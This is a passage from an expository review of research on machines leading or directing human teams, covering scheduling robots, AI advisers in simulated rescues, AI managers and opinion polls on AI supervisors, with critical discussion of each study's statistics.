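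Some users wanted a say in when Friday could act, so Scerri and colleagues gave them a tool for setting limits. A user could, for example, forbid Friday to move a meeting to lunchtime or require it to ask first in the last five minutes before a meeting. Friday then worked out the best strategy within those limits. Control of the switch was therefore shared, with Friday managing individual handovers and people deciding in advance, when they had time to think, which handovers were possible.

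Users adjusted as well, and some started arriving a minute or two early in case their assistant classed them as late and delayed the meeting. Some also disliked having their location shown on a web page. The users were colleagues of the system's designers, and a mistake wasted half an hour of their time. The study shows that the method was tolerable in daily use, but it had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much better the office ran because of it.

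### Inferring who follows whom

Friday's programmers had specified who the team leader was, but many groups have no appointed leader, or have one whom nobody follows. The project description *Influencing Human Robot Teams* argues that designers too often fix the roles of leader and follower in advance, whereas members of successful human teams take, give up or share the lead as the task changes. To join such a team, a robot must first identify who is leading.

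Movement offers one clue. In an experiment on small walking groups, researchers asked two groups of people to walk together and to turn or change speed whenever they liked. Nobody had an assigned role. The researchers then compared each pair of walkers using cross-correlation, which measures how closely one person's movements match another's after a delay:

C(τ) = corr[x(t), y(t + τ)]

Here x and y are the two walkers' movements over time and τ is the delay. If the match is best when τ is 0.8 seconds, the second walker tends to do what the first did 0.8 seconds earlier, and is probably following. Repeating the calculation over short periods shows whether the leader changes. In these groups, leadership depended partly on where a person was walking and partly on how that person usually moved.

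Once a robot has estimated how likely each person is to follow each of the others, it can draw the group as a network with an arrow from each follower to the person followed. Suppose four volunteers are heading for the warehouse and the robot wants them at the school. Karl follows Ines with a probability of 0.8, Oleg follows her with 0.6, and Mona follows Karl with 0.7. If the robot persuades Ines, it can expect 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + (0.8 × 0.7), or about 3 people, to reach the school. Persuading Karl would bring an expected 1.7 people, and persuading Mona would bring only Mona. The robot could also try to get Ines to follow it. Li, Kwon and Sadigh study this kind of influence in *Influencing leading and following in human-robot teams*.

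The numbers in this example are invented, and real ones would be unreliable, because two people who turn one after the other might both be avoiding the same puddle. Moving first is also a narrow kind of leadership. *Understanding Entrainment in Human Groups* (2024) reports on people who coordinated the pace of a shared manual task. In pairs, participants often saw the person whose part of the task set the pace as the leader, even if that person was just slow. Leadership was less clear in groups of three. One member said there was no leader, then added that she followed another member because that person had gone first, so a robot that measured timing would have identified a leader where the group saw none.

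Steering through a network also differs from the open exchange of claims and grants that DeRue and Ashford describe. If a robot quietly redirects Ines, Mona never learns that it claimed leadership, so she can't refuse the claim.

Leading people openly is still hard for robots. *LeadVLA* (2026) describes a robot that guides one designated person along a given route. It keeps the route as a fixed reference and learns how to adjust its pace and exact path to the follower and the surroundings. It performs much worse than a person when obstacles, several people and uncertainty about whom to lead occur together. It also leads only by moving, and doesn't turn round, gesture or tell the follower to hurry up.

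### Claiming and granting with drones

More's dissertation is the most direct attempt to build shared leadership into a human-autonomy team. It begins with a review of shared leadership in human teams, which found that people decide whom to follow based on trust and proven competence. More then ran two experiments to test whether people judge drones as potential leaders in the same way.

In an experiment from More's dissertation, participants worked through a series of object-recognition tasks in a simulated search and rescue, assigning several drones and choosing which should lead. Participants rated each drone's competence and how much they trusted it, and More turned these ratings into a Trust-Competence-Identity Network that changed from one task to the next. The network can show whether a participant's opinion of a drone is rising or falling.

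Across all the participants, competence predicted which drone they would choose as leader. More found this using logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with another quantity. To study individuals, More used temporal exponential random graph models, which estimate how likely a link in a network is to form or persist given the surrounding and earlier links. At this level trust mattered too, but its role varied with the person's own experience of the drones.

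A designer could therefore estimate from a drone's record how likely people in general are to let it lead. Predicting what a particular dispatcher will do would require knowing her history with it. If she watched it miss a survivor last week, she might still distrust it even though it is right 92 percent of the time.

In the other experiment's procedure, a person and an agent could each claim the lead or grant it. If both claimed, they were in conflict, and if both granted, nobody led. The pattern was complementary when one claimed and the other granted. More found that participants moved toward complementary patterns as they gained experience, and that trust affected how quickly they did so. The experiment suggests that the reinforcement DeRue and Ashford predicted can happen even when one party is a machine.

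More also compared shared leadership with conventional centralized leadership, in which authority stays in one place. Teams performed better under shared leadership. Participants also reported more collaboration and more deference to expertise, on a questionnaire More had adapted from ones for human teams. The dissertation's abstract gives the direction of the effect but not its size or the number of participants, so readers can't judge from it whether the gain would justify the effort of building such a system.

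The task probably favoured shared leadership. Recognising an object has a right answer, which the member with the best view or training is likely to find. When competence differs from one picture to the next and everyone can soon see who was right, letting the expert lead should help. But people may never learn whether a decision to abandon the northern half of a town was correct, so the competence ratings that guided More's participants would have little basis. Competing claims to the lead might also do more harm. Over a photograph they delay the team by a few seconds, but if the dispatcher and the agent both claim the lead while the medic stands at a fallen wall, she gets two sets of directions.

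## Experiments in which a machine directs people

More's participants could choose whether a drone should lead. In other experiments, a machine assigned people's work or told them what to do next, so researchers could observe whether people followed its instructions and whether the team did better as a result. One can happen without the other. If the medic in the earthquake search follows every instruction from the drone agent, she will also follow the one that sends her down the flooded river path.

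Few experiments have given a machine full command, so much of the evidence comes from machines that performed a single leadership function or gave advice that people could reject.

### A robot that assigns the work

In *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) had people assemble a Lego model in a miniature factory. The model came in eight kits. Fetching a kit meant collecting it from one of two inspection stations, checking its parts and carrying it to a bench for assembly. The participant and an assistant, who was one of the researchers, could fetch and build kits. The team's robot could only fetch them, and took two minutes each time.

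The work was hard to plan because three members could fetch but there were only two stations, and no two members could use the same station at once. The team also had to finish building each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

Each of the 24 participants worked under three arrangements, in varying order. Under manual control, the participant assigned all 16 jobs. Under shared control, the participant chose their own jobs and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant. Under robot control, the robot assigned every job, including the participant's.

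The robot's scheduling software looked for an even division of work. One way to express this goal is to make the busiest member's workload as small as possible:

minimise maxₘ Σⱼ Cₘⱼ Aₘⱼ

Here Cₘⱼ is the time member m needs for job j, and Aₘⱼ is 1 if that member gets the job and 0 otherwise. Suppose a draft plan gives the participant 7 minutes of work, the assistant 6 and the robot 8. One of the robot's fetching jobs takes it two minutes but would take the assistant one. Moving that job to the assistant changes the loads to 7, 7 and 6, so the busiest member has 7 minutes of work instead of 8. After dividing the work, the software put the jobs in order, checking that each could start without breaking a deadline. It repeated this for different divisions of the work and kept the best schedule.

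| Average time in seconds | Manual control | Shared control | Robot control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 315 | 108 | 30 |
| Assembly | 582 | 564 | 520 |
| Total | 897 | 672 | 550 |

Robot control saved nearly six minutes compared with manual control, and more than four-fifths of the saving came from planning. Participants planned with pen and paper, and each planned for the whole team only once, so practice or a good planning tool would probably have narrowed the gap. The better plans themselves shortened assembly by about 11 percent.

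Gombolay and colleagues found that participants rated the robot and the team highest under robot control, and were most willing to work with the robot again under that arrangement. The researchers had expected participants to prefer shared control, because it gave them a say in their own work without the burden of planning everyone else's. One participant said that planning for three had been "a headache". But another wrote that there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers", and some suggested that the robot should assign the jobs but let people override it.

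Participants who kept some control also divided the work differently than the software would have. They gave themselves 11 to 12 percent more work than the robot gave them. They also tended to have the robot fetch parts for them instead of for the assistant. The researchers noticed both habits only after the experiment, and acknowledge that people might drop them once working with a robot became routine.

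To find out whether the robot itself mattered, the researchers repeated the experiment with a human co-leader who fetched at the robot's slow pace. This person pretended to write a schedule while an experimenter ran the same software. Participants felt that the human co-leader liked, trusted and respected them more than the robot did. However, the right to assign work raised people's opinion of the robot more than their opinion of the human. Under shared control, people with a human co-leader gave themselves about 11 percent less work than the software would have, whereas those with a robot gave themselves about 12 percent more.

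These results concern one leadership function. Under all three arrangements, software decided the order of the jobs and sent messages telling each member when to start, so participants took some instructions from a machine even under manual control. They also could not refuse a job. The study shows that people can be glad to have a machine plan their work when its plans are good, but it can't show what they would do if given a bad plan.

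### Good and bad advice on a labour ward

Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, deliberately gave people bad recommendations. The 24 participants were doctors and nurses who played a resource nurse in a simulated hospital labour ward. A resource nurse assigns nurses to patients and patients to rooms. A small humanoid robot or an ordinary computer offered recommendations, and the participant clicked a button to accept or reject each one.

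The software learned to make assignments from nurses' decisions rather than from programmed rules, because experts can usually name the things they consider but find it harder to explain how they weigh them. Seven resource nurses played the simulation for a total of two and a half hours, which produced about 3,000 recorded decisions. The software compared each option a nurse had chosen with the options she had passed over, and learned to predict which of any two options a nurse would prefer. To make a recommendation, it compared the available options in pairs and picked the one it most often predicted a nurse would prefer.

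To generate bad advice, the researchers reversed the procedure and picked the option that lost most often. This option was often impossible, such as putting a new patient in an occupied room. Some of the time, they chose only from options that were possible but poor, such as assigning a new patient to a nurse who already had patients.

Each participant played four ten-minute games, two with the robot and two with the computer. The advice was good in two successive games and bad in the other two, and nobody told the participants which was which.

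| Response to advice | Robot | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 188 of 208 (90%) | 176 of 203 (87%) |
| Bad advice rejected | 178 of 204 (87%) | 193 of 214 (90%) |

The participants were right 89 percent of the time. Accepting every recommendation would have made them right only about half the time, so they were clearly judging the advice. They accepted 47 of the 418 bad recommendations and rejected 47 of the 411 good ones. Their trust ratings averaged 5.17 out of 7 when the advice was good and 3.22 when it was bad.

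The robot's physical presence made no significant difference to overall error rates, but Gombolay and colleagues argue that it helped when the quality of advice changed between the second and third games. Participants advised by the computer accepted 6.7 percent of bad advice in their second game of receiving it, while those who had just switched from good advice accepted 17.6 percent. The rise with the robot was smaller and not significant.

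That argument needs more evidence. The paper reports a p-value of 0.036 for the computer, which corresponds to a one-sided test, although its overall comparisons of error rates are two-sided. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. A different test, comparing error rates before and after the change for both kinds of adviser, gave a stronger result (p = 0.002). But a significant rise with the computer and a non-significant rise with the robot do not by themselves show that the two rises differed.

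The larger difficulty is judging how reassuring the 89 percent is, because the error rates combine impossible advice with advice that was merely poor. An experienced nurse can see at once that a room is occupied, but the combined rates don't show how well participants handled plausible mistakes, which a competent machine is more likely to make. The researchers also point out that high acceptance doesn't prove that the supposedly good advice was good, though they had hospital experts review what the software had learned.

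The machine only gave advice here, and rejecting a recommendation took one click. If the hospital had told staff to follow the machine unless they could justify a refusal, they might have accepted more of its bad recommendations. Gombolay and colleagues later took a robot to a real labour ward for a pilot demonstration, where it read the ward's status board through a camera and recommended assignments to the resource nurse.

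### When people obey a faulty machine

Participants in other experiments were much less critical than those doctors and nurses. Gombolay and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people during a mock building fire. Every participant followed it, even when it took unsafe routes or appeared to malfunction. In an earlier study that they cite, people were more willing to carry out an unusual request from a robot in the room than from one on a video screen.

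Gombolay and colleagues suggest that expertise protected their participants. This is plausible, because a nurse can compare a recommendation with what she would have done, while a visitor in a burning building may have no better idea of where the exit is. But the situations also differed in danger, the kind of task and how easily people could refuse. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that puts experts and novices in the same situation.

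People may find it easier to resist an instruction when the problem with it is moral. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott found that people were less likely to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. This is compatible with the results of the mock fire, because people can see what is wrong with an unethical instruction but may not learn that a robot's route is unsafe until they reach the end of it.

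Lower compliance with an AI is useful when its instructions are unethical, but it would be harmful if it extended to sound instructions, for instance if a medic hesitated over an unpleasant but necessary order to leave one victim for another. Experiments on obedience therefore need to include both good and bad instructions, as the labour-ward study did.

### AI advisers in simulated rescues

The Lego and labour-ward experiments dealt with assigning work. A leader also has to watch the team and step in when something goes wrong. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, tried to build machines that could do this in a programme called Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST).

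In the programme's third study, teams of three searched a partly collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. The medic diagnosed injuries, the engineer could clear rubble but moved slowly, and the transporter moved fast and carried a device that detected victims. The team could stabilise a critically injured victim only when two members were close by. *TRIBE* (2026), which analyses the teams' conversations, describes two 17-minute missions per team, each starting with two minutes of compulsory planning. Some teams had one of six AI advisers, each made by a different research group, while others had a human adviser or none.

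The AI advisers could see everything the team members did and saw, but did not know in advance where the victims were. They sent text messages to one, two or all three team members. They could not give orders or move victims themselves, so they could affect the score only by changing what people did.

Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*, describe an adviser that estimated qualities it could not observe directly, such as coordination and motivation, from measures of the team's effort, communication, trust and unanswered requests. Programs written by other research groups supplied these measures, and the adviser used no information about the building.

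The method is called a partially observable Markov decision process. It extends the planning method behind the Friday assistants to cases where the true situation is hidden. Suppose the adviser thinks a team is equally likely to be well or badly coordinated. A well-coordinated team has a 60 percent chance of making progress on a joint task in the next minute, and a badly coordinated one has a 30 percent chance. If the minute passes without progress, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the team is well coordinated:

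(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.36

The adviser then calculates which message, if any, should improve the team most. The numbers in this example are invented. In the actual model, Pynadath and colleagues set the strength of each link by hand, using background knowledge and what they call "significant guesswork".

Thirteen teams worked with this adviser. They had the worst mission scores of any group and were the worst at finishing tasks they had started. They had also done worse on tests of gaming skill beforehand, so the adviser may not have caused these results. However, they had the best score for collective effort, ahead even of the teams with a human adviser.

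Across the whole study, teams with a human adviser did not score significantly better than teams with none, so a machine adviser could match a human one without measurably helping its team. The result also suggests that advice of any kind could help only to a limited extent, perhaps because people were busy with a short mission and were not obliged to listen to anyone.

### Which messages changed what people did

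Pynadath and colleagues limited their adviser to one message of each type per mission so they could compare a team's behaviour before and after each message. In one type, the adviser pointed out that a particular player had failed to respond to a teammate's requests. Unanswered requests became less frequent after this message in 12 of the 18 missions where the adviser sent it. In another type, the adviser suggested that someone help a player whose requests were piling up. That problem became less frequent in only 2 of 20 missions.

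The researchers suggest that the reminder about helping was irrelevant to the team's goals, since unanswered requests of that kind had almost no correlation with the final score. The wording may also have mattered, because a suggestion that "someone" should help lets each player assume that another will, whereas a message about one person's failure to respond makes it clear who should act.

Even the better result is weak evidence. If a fall and a rise were equally likely, at least 12 falls out of 18 would happen by chance about 12 percent of the time. Because the adviser stepped in when a team was doing unusually badly, some improvement was likely anyway. A fairer test would keep the adviser silent in a random half of the cases where it would otherwise have stepped in, and compare what happened next.

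The other advisers behaved very differently. *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2023) counted 2,067 messages in 232 missions, about nine per mission. Some advisers often praised and encouraged their teams, and others never did. *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023) sorted the messages by content and looked for links with each team's score in its second mission.

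| Type of message | Share of all messages | Correlation of its share with mission score |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | 3.2% | 0.32 |
| Mission status | 6.5% | 0.25 |
| Motivation | 30.2% | −0.24 |

Teams scored higher when more of their messages contained useful facts, such as the location of a victim who was ready to be moved or the number of minutes left. They scored lower when more of the messages were encouragement. In one mission, an adviser sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes, which a team could easily find distracting.

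But the correlations can't show that encouragement did harm. An adviser might send more of it to teams that were already struggling. The three figures are also connected, because a larger share of encouragement means a smaller share of facts. Each research group also built its adviser differently, so a type of message could appear harmful because an adviser with other weaknesses sent most of it.

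Players could leave markers on the map to show teammates where victims and hazards were. With one adviser, teams that received a larger share of reminders about markers placed fewer markers (a correlation of −0.60). The reminders may have put people off, or the adviser may have kept reminding teams that weren't using markers. Bendell and colleagues present their results as exploratory. They looked at many combinations of adviser, message and outcome without tightening the threshold for statistical significance, so some of the links are probably due to chance.

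More recent work has tested a coach against a control group. *Socratic* (2025) describes an AI coach that first learns from recorded data how team members behave when they have a particular intention, such as rescuing victims at City Hall. It then interrupts a team during the task when it judges that advice would help. The researchers subtracted a penalty for the time that people spent reading and answering each message:

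score = R − C

Here R is the reward the team earned and C is the total cost of the interruptions. Control teams had no interruptions, so their cost was zero. To do better than no coach, the coach therefore had to raise a team's reward by more than the cost of its interruptions. *Socratic* reports better teamwork with the coach in two tasks, Movers and Flood, where it intervened an average of only 3.9 and 2.3 times respectively.

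*Socratic*'s coach modelled what people were trying to do in the task, whereas Pynadath and colleagues' adviser modelled only the general quality of their teamwork. That may help explain why only *Socratic*'s coach raised scores, but the tasks and comparisons were too different to be sure. A current language model could certainly write better encouragement than the ASIST advisers did, but it would still have to judge when a team needed a message.

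### From an hour to a working life

The Lego trials took about 15 minutes each, the nurses played for 40 minutes in total, and the ASIST teams had two short missions. People can tolerate almost any supervisor for that long. The sessions were too short for participants to lose the skill of planning their own work or to find ways of gaming the machine's measures. Nobody's pay or promotion depended on the machine's assessment, and anyone who disliked its instructions could go home at the end of the session without arguing about them. Even the preference for robot control in the Lego factory might have faded if participants had built a hundred models.

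According to rp.gr, a Greek news site relaying a BBC report, one comparison took place at a marketing agency that employs university students. The agency tested an AI manager made by the American company Inspira. The students worked remotely with flexible hours. The AI manager helped them plan their schedules, reminded them of deadlines, checked their timekeeping and recorded how long they spent on each client. It also answered questions and suggested improvements to their writing.

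Inspira ran the study with academics from Columbia, Arizona State and the University of Wisconsin. Twenty-six of the agency's 83 employees took part, in three groups. One group had a human manager, one had the AI, and one had both.

| Result | Human manager | AI manager | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees planned their working days in advance | 45% | 44% | 72% |
| Employees logged in on time | 44% | 42% | 46% |

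The AI manager did about as well as the human on both measures. The combination did much better on planning but barely changed punctuality. If the groups were of similar size, each had only eight or nine people. In a group of nine, one person planning every day instead of 45 percent of days would raise the group's rate by about 6 percentage points, so a few well-organised students could account for much of the difference. Employees with two managers may also have planned more because they received more reminders, in which case a second human manager might have worked just as well.

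Both measures are about compliance, and a student can log in on time, follow a neat plan and still write poor advertisements. The agency's senior manager said his staff worked faster with the AI and that he got on better with them because he no longer spent every conversation solving problems. This is encouraging, but it is one manager's impression, and Inspira had an obvious interest in the study's outcome.

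A machine can also supervise people by judging their finished work. *The rise of the bot boss*, from the University of Colorado Boulder, describes a study of ClueBot that Jason Thatcher and colleagues published in MIS Quarterly in January 2026. Wikipedia introduced ClueBot in 2010 to remove vandalism automatically. It caught about 70 percent of the edits that people had identified as vandalism, but it could also reverse edits that volunteers had made in good faith.

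The researchers analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders during the bot's approval process, rather than running an experiment. Contributors objected to being judged by software. They could not change the bot themselves, so they appealed to the committee that decided what it was allowed to do, and the committee went to the developers. The developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and created a formal way to challenge its decisions. The bot's error rate fell over time.

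In DeRue and Ashford's terms, the contributors granted part of the bot's claim to authority and refused the rest. Thatcher calls the result a negotiation, although the bot's developers negotiated on its behalf. A short experiment could have recorded the editors' irritation at having their work removed, but not the appeals process that resulted from it. Without a comparison, it is hard to say how much the objections improved the bot, since its developers would presumably have kept fixing mistakes without them.

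Wikipedia was also an unusually favourable place for such a dispute, because the debate was public, a committee had power over the bot, and the volunteer contributors could stop editing if they lost. An employee scheduled by another company's software may be able to appeal only to the manager who bought it.

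## Surveys and scenario studies of machine leaders

Few people have had a machine for a boss, so researchers and pollsters usually ask them to imagine one. This method costs little and can cover decisions that an experimenter could hardly let a machine actually make, such as disciplining an employee. The answers vary widely. Some workers expect a computer to show more integrity than a human manager, yet in one national poll four out of five people said they would refuse a job under an AI supervisor.

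### Rating a leader on paper

In a scenario study, participants read a short description of a situation, imagine themselves in it and fill in a questionnaire. Researchers write two or more versions of the text and assign them at random. For the earthquake search, half of the participants might read that the dispatcher sent the medic south by the river path, and the other half that the drone agent sent her. If the texts are otherwise identical and the groups are large enough, researchers can attribute a difference in average ratings to having a machine as the leader.

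That effect is on what people expect. A participant who rates her trust in the agent at 6 out of 7 has not had to walk down the river path, and she might act with more or less trust than her rating suggests. The participants in the mock fire followed a robot that seemed to be malfunctioning, and presumably few of them would have predicted this beforehand. Someone else might approve of an AI manager in a survey but resent it after a month of working to its schedules.

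Researchers also use the same words for different things. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, cites a study of 83 papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions, which found that many defined trust incompletely or not at all. Rating scales leave out people's reasons as well. In *Synthetic Authority* (2023), which reports no results, Sengupta and McNeese proposed workshops where participants would become the central characters in stories about future teams and discuss what they would want from an autonomous leader.

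### Discipline, mentoring and scheduling

*The automation of leadership functions* (Höddinghaus, Sondern and Hertel, 2020) gave 333 workers descriptions of hypothetical work situations. The leader was either a human or a computer, and the decision concerned either discipline or mentoring.

Participants rated the computer higher on integrity and transparency, and the human higher on benevolence and adaptability. In research on trust, integrity usually means keeping to acceptable principles, and benevolence means caring about the other person's good. Surprisingly, participants saw no difference in the two leaders' capacity to process data.

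These ratings did not depend on whether the decision was about discipline or mentoring. Participants who found a leader trustworthy also trusted it more, and those who trusted it more tended to see its decision as fairer and the organisation as more supportive. As in surveys of human teams, a participant's good general impression of the leader could have raised every score.

These workers expected a machine to be a less adaptable leader than a human, a result that matters most to a team whose plan has just failed. But they were rating their idea of a computer and had not watched one deal with a disruption.

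It may have made no difference whether the scenario described discipline or mentoring because both require judging a person. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes research in which the kind of task did matter. For mechanical tasks such as assigning work or scheduling, people judged human and algorithmic decisions to be similarly fair and trustworthy. They associated algorithms with efficiency and objectivity, and valued humans for their authority and the social recognition they could give. A medic might be equally content to have the agent or the dispatcher assign her sector, but care more about the dispatcher's praise.

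### An AI team leader that succeeds or fails

According to the same review, evidence on how citizens perceive algorithmic fairness comes almost entirely from Western democracies. Jia and Zhang (2024) ran two scenario experiments in China for *Artificial Intelligence Agents as Team Leaders*. They measured team climate (clear goals, safety in taking part, commitment to doing the task well, and support for innovation) and members' belief that their team can do its work, which they call team effectiveness.

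In the first experiment, 116 students read about a team led by either an AI or a human. In the second, 100 people read about an AI or human leader whose performance had been either good or bad, with 25 people reading each of the four versions.

| Average rating | AI leader, performance not varied | Human leader, performance not varied | AI leader, poor performance | Human leader, poor performance | AI leader, good performance | Human leader, good performance |
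|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | 6.07 | 1.53 | 3.54 | 3.66 | 5.33 | 5.23 |
| Safety in taking part | 5.46 | 1.65 | 2.56 | 2.91 | 4.60 | 4.79 |
| Commitment to the task | 5.82 | 2.61 | 3.12 | 2.96 | 4.95 | 5.25 |
| Support for innovation | 3.75 | 4.50 | 3.05 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 5.44 |
| Team climate overall | 5.28 | 2.57 | 3.07 | 3.20 | 4.77 | 5.18 |
| Team effectiveness | 4.40 | 4.51 | 3.31 | 3.35 | 4.92 | 5.13 |

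(The article prints 0.646 for the students' rating of commitment under a human leader, which is the AI group's standard deviation repeated by mistake. The overall climate score and the significance test both imply a value of about 2.61.)

Jia and Zhang expected the AI to do well on climate because employees would think it less likely to play favourites, make empty promises or take credit for their work. Their reasoning fits the high ratings for integrity in the German study. But the students' ratings are hard to believe. The gap for clear goals is more than six standard deviations, so the two groups' answers can hardly have overlapped. Swapping "human" for "AI" in a text rarely has so large an effect, and the two descriptions may have differed in other ways.

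The AI's advantage disappeared in the experiment that varied performance. Good performance raised the climate rating by 1.7 points for the AI leader and 2.0 for the human leader, while the difference between the two leaders slightly favoured the human. People apparently relied less on their general ideas about machines and bosses once they knew how well the leader had performed.

Jia and Zhang predicted that performance would matter more for an AI leader, because people lose confidence in machines faster than in each other. They found no such interaction for climate (p = 0.83) or effectiveness (p = 0.59), although with groups of 25 they could easily have missed a moderate one. They report support for their prediction that AI-led teams would seem less effective, but the students' ratings differed by only 0.11 (p = 0.69).

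The human leader scored higher throughout on only one part of climate, support for innovation, and the gap was widest between successful human and machine leaders. Like the workers who considered a computer less adaptable, these participants seem to have expected a machine leader to keep them to the plan.

### Autonomy at different stages of an incident

*Adapt and Overcome* reports a factorial survey of 103 people on how much freedom an AI teammate should have at each stage of incident response, which means dealing with an emergency or a security breach. In a factorial survey, each participant rates several scenarios that differ in more than one feature, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the ratings. This survey had ten scenarios, and 22 of the participants then explained their views in interviews.

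The results suggest tying an agent's autonomy to the team's work cycle. If a stage has formal procedures and predictable tasks, designers can set the agent's autonomy in advance and let it change automatically. Stages with looser procedures need more human oversight. In the earthquake search, the agent might carry out the planned northern sweep alone but have to consult the dispatcher after the wall collapses.

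That preference is understandable, but the dispatcher would have to do the most when she has the least time. Someone reading a scenario can consider what to allow the agent without being interrupted by a radio. *Adapt and Overcome* also concludes that agents should adapt dynamically, much as people do, and a rigid rule for each stage would not achieve that by itself.

### Polls about an AI boss

Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 American adults for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by dialling random telephone numbers in March 2026, whereas scenario studies usually recruit whoever is available. The poll has a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. Interviewers asked whether people would be willing to have a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and setting their schedule. Fifteen percent said they would be, and 80 percent said they would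 not.

In other research, people judged algorithms about as fair as humans at these mechanical tasks. Participants in the Lego factory even preferred the robot to assign all the work. But they were rating a few minutes of planning they had just experienced, whereas the poll was about a whole job. A person can think a program would draw up a fair rota and still not want it as a supervisor.

Other studies measure several judgements about AI leaders separately, whereas a poll with one yes-or-no question records only whether people would refuse one. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), participants rated an AI manager from 0 to 10 for trustworthiness, competence and fairness in deciding on awards for a team. They also rated their willingness to work under it and its suitability as a leader and as a teammate.

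The choice of answers a survey offers can also affect its results. Quinnipiac University also asked whose reading of a medical scan people would want if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Three percent chose the AI alone, 14 percent the human alone, and 81 percent both. The question about supervisors didn't offer "both" as an answer, so some people who refused an AI boss might accept one that shared the job with a human manager.

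| Group | Willing to have an AI supervisor | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| Born 1997–2008 | 18% | 82% |
| Born 1981–1996 | 19% | 76% |
| Born 1965–1980 | 12% | 83% |
| Born 1946–1964 | 13% | 80% |
| Born 1928–1945 | 7% | 78% |
| White-collar workers | 11% | 88% |
| Blue-collar workers | 16% | 81% |

White-collar workers were more likely than blue-collar workers to use AI in their jobs (about half did, compared with 18 percent), but they were if anything less willing to have an AI supervisor. This difference in willingness may be due to chance, because the margins of error are larger for subgroups. White-collar workers may also have more freedom to lose under an AI supervisor, and using a program is a poor guide to whether someone would accept orders from one.

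Businessolver, which sells software for managing employee benefits, reported a much more favourable figure. Its 2025 survey found that 42 percent of workers would be comfortable reporting to an AI manager, up from 26 percent a year earlier, according to the business magazine Success. Success gives neither the question's wording nor the sample size. Businessolver surveyed workers instead of all adults, but this cannot explain the gap, because both white-collar and blue-collar workers were overwhelmingly unwilling in the Quinnipiac poll. It may simply be easier to say one would be comfortable reporting to an AI manager than to agree to take the job.

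The rise is plausible, since Gallup (2026) describes two years of improving American attitudes toward AI before 2026. But attitudes then cooled, particularly among young adults. In the Quinnipiac polls, the share of people who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. Together, these trends are a reason not to assume the vendor's figure will keep rising, although neither is about AI managers specifically.

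### Calling the software an employee

People can judge the same work differently when its source is labelled differently. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* describes experiments in which people rated otherwise identical AI managers differently depending on whether researchers presented them as male or female. *AI is Here to Stay*, a paper on leadership and followership, cites research in which people preferred feedback from an AI only when they believed a human had written it.

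In the draft paper *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a job title, measuring what people did as well as what they thought. The paper comes from Boston University and the Boston Consulting Group's research institute. Of the 1,261 human resources and finance managers surveyed, 23 percent worked in organisations that listed AI agents on staff or workflow charts.

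In the experiment, 813 managers had 20 minutes to check five documents containing deliberate errors. Some read that they had produced the documents with an AI tool. Others read that the documents came from either ALEX-3, an AI employee that reported to them, or a human employee called Alex. The managers were in charge in every case, so the experiment was about supervising an AI rather than obeying one.

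Wiles and colleagues scored accuracy with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of flagged passages that were real errors, and R is the share of real errors that the manager flagged. If the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags ten passages, eight of them correctly, P is 0.8, R is 0.4 and F1 is about 0.53.

The label had no significant effect on any main outcome across all the managers, but it did have effects among those whose employers already had AI agents on their organisation charts.

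| Outcome | AI on the chart: result with "tool" | AI on the chart: change with "AI employee" | No AI on the chart: result with "tool" | No AI on the chart: change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | 0.44 | −0.07 | 0.49 | +0.02 |
| Requested further review at a possible cost | 50% | +22 points | 45% | −3 points |
| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points | 62% | +1 point |
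| Responsibility managers assigned to the AI | 19% | +8 points | 12% | +2 points |

The managers may have treated ALEX-3 as someone else to blame. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* reports that one manager, whose organisation has an agent named Kevin, told the researchers that people there ask why Kevin made a mistake. The extra requests for review are less damning, because managers who had caught under half of the errors earned money by asking for another check.

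If the same 23 percent applied to the managers who finished the experiment, only about 60 people from organisations with AI on the chart saw each version. Wiles and colleagues also could not assign managers to such organisations at random, although differences in AI use, industry and company size did not produce the same pattern. The versions differed in more than the stated author, although HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes that as the only detail that changed. The finance managers read that they had only recently started using the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. A longer record might justify lighter checking, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the human Alex had also been there for six months and managers did not check his drafts less accurately.

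Popular accounts have made the result sound more general. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) summarise their *Harvard Business Review* article in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*. They report an 18 percent drop in errors found and the same shifts in responsibility, but do not mention that the effects depended on the manager's organisation. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, adds that the label made managers worry more about their jobs and trust their organisations less in how they would use AI. The March draft found no effect of the label on job worries, and reported lower trust only as a correlation with how leaders talked about AI. HRD mentions a July version of the paper, so some figures may have changed.

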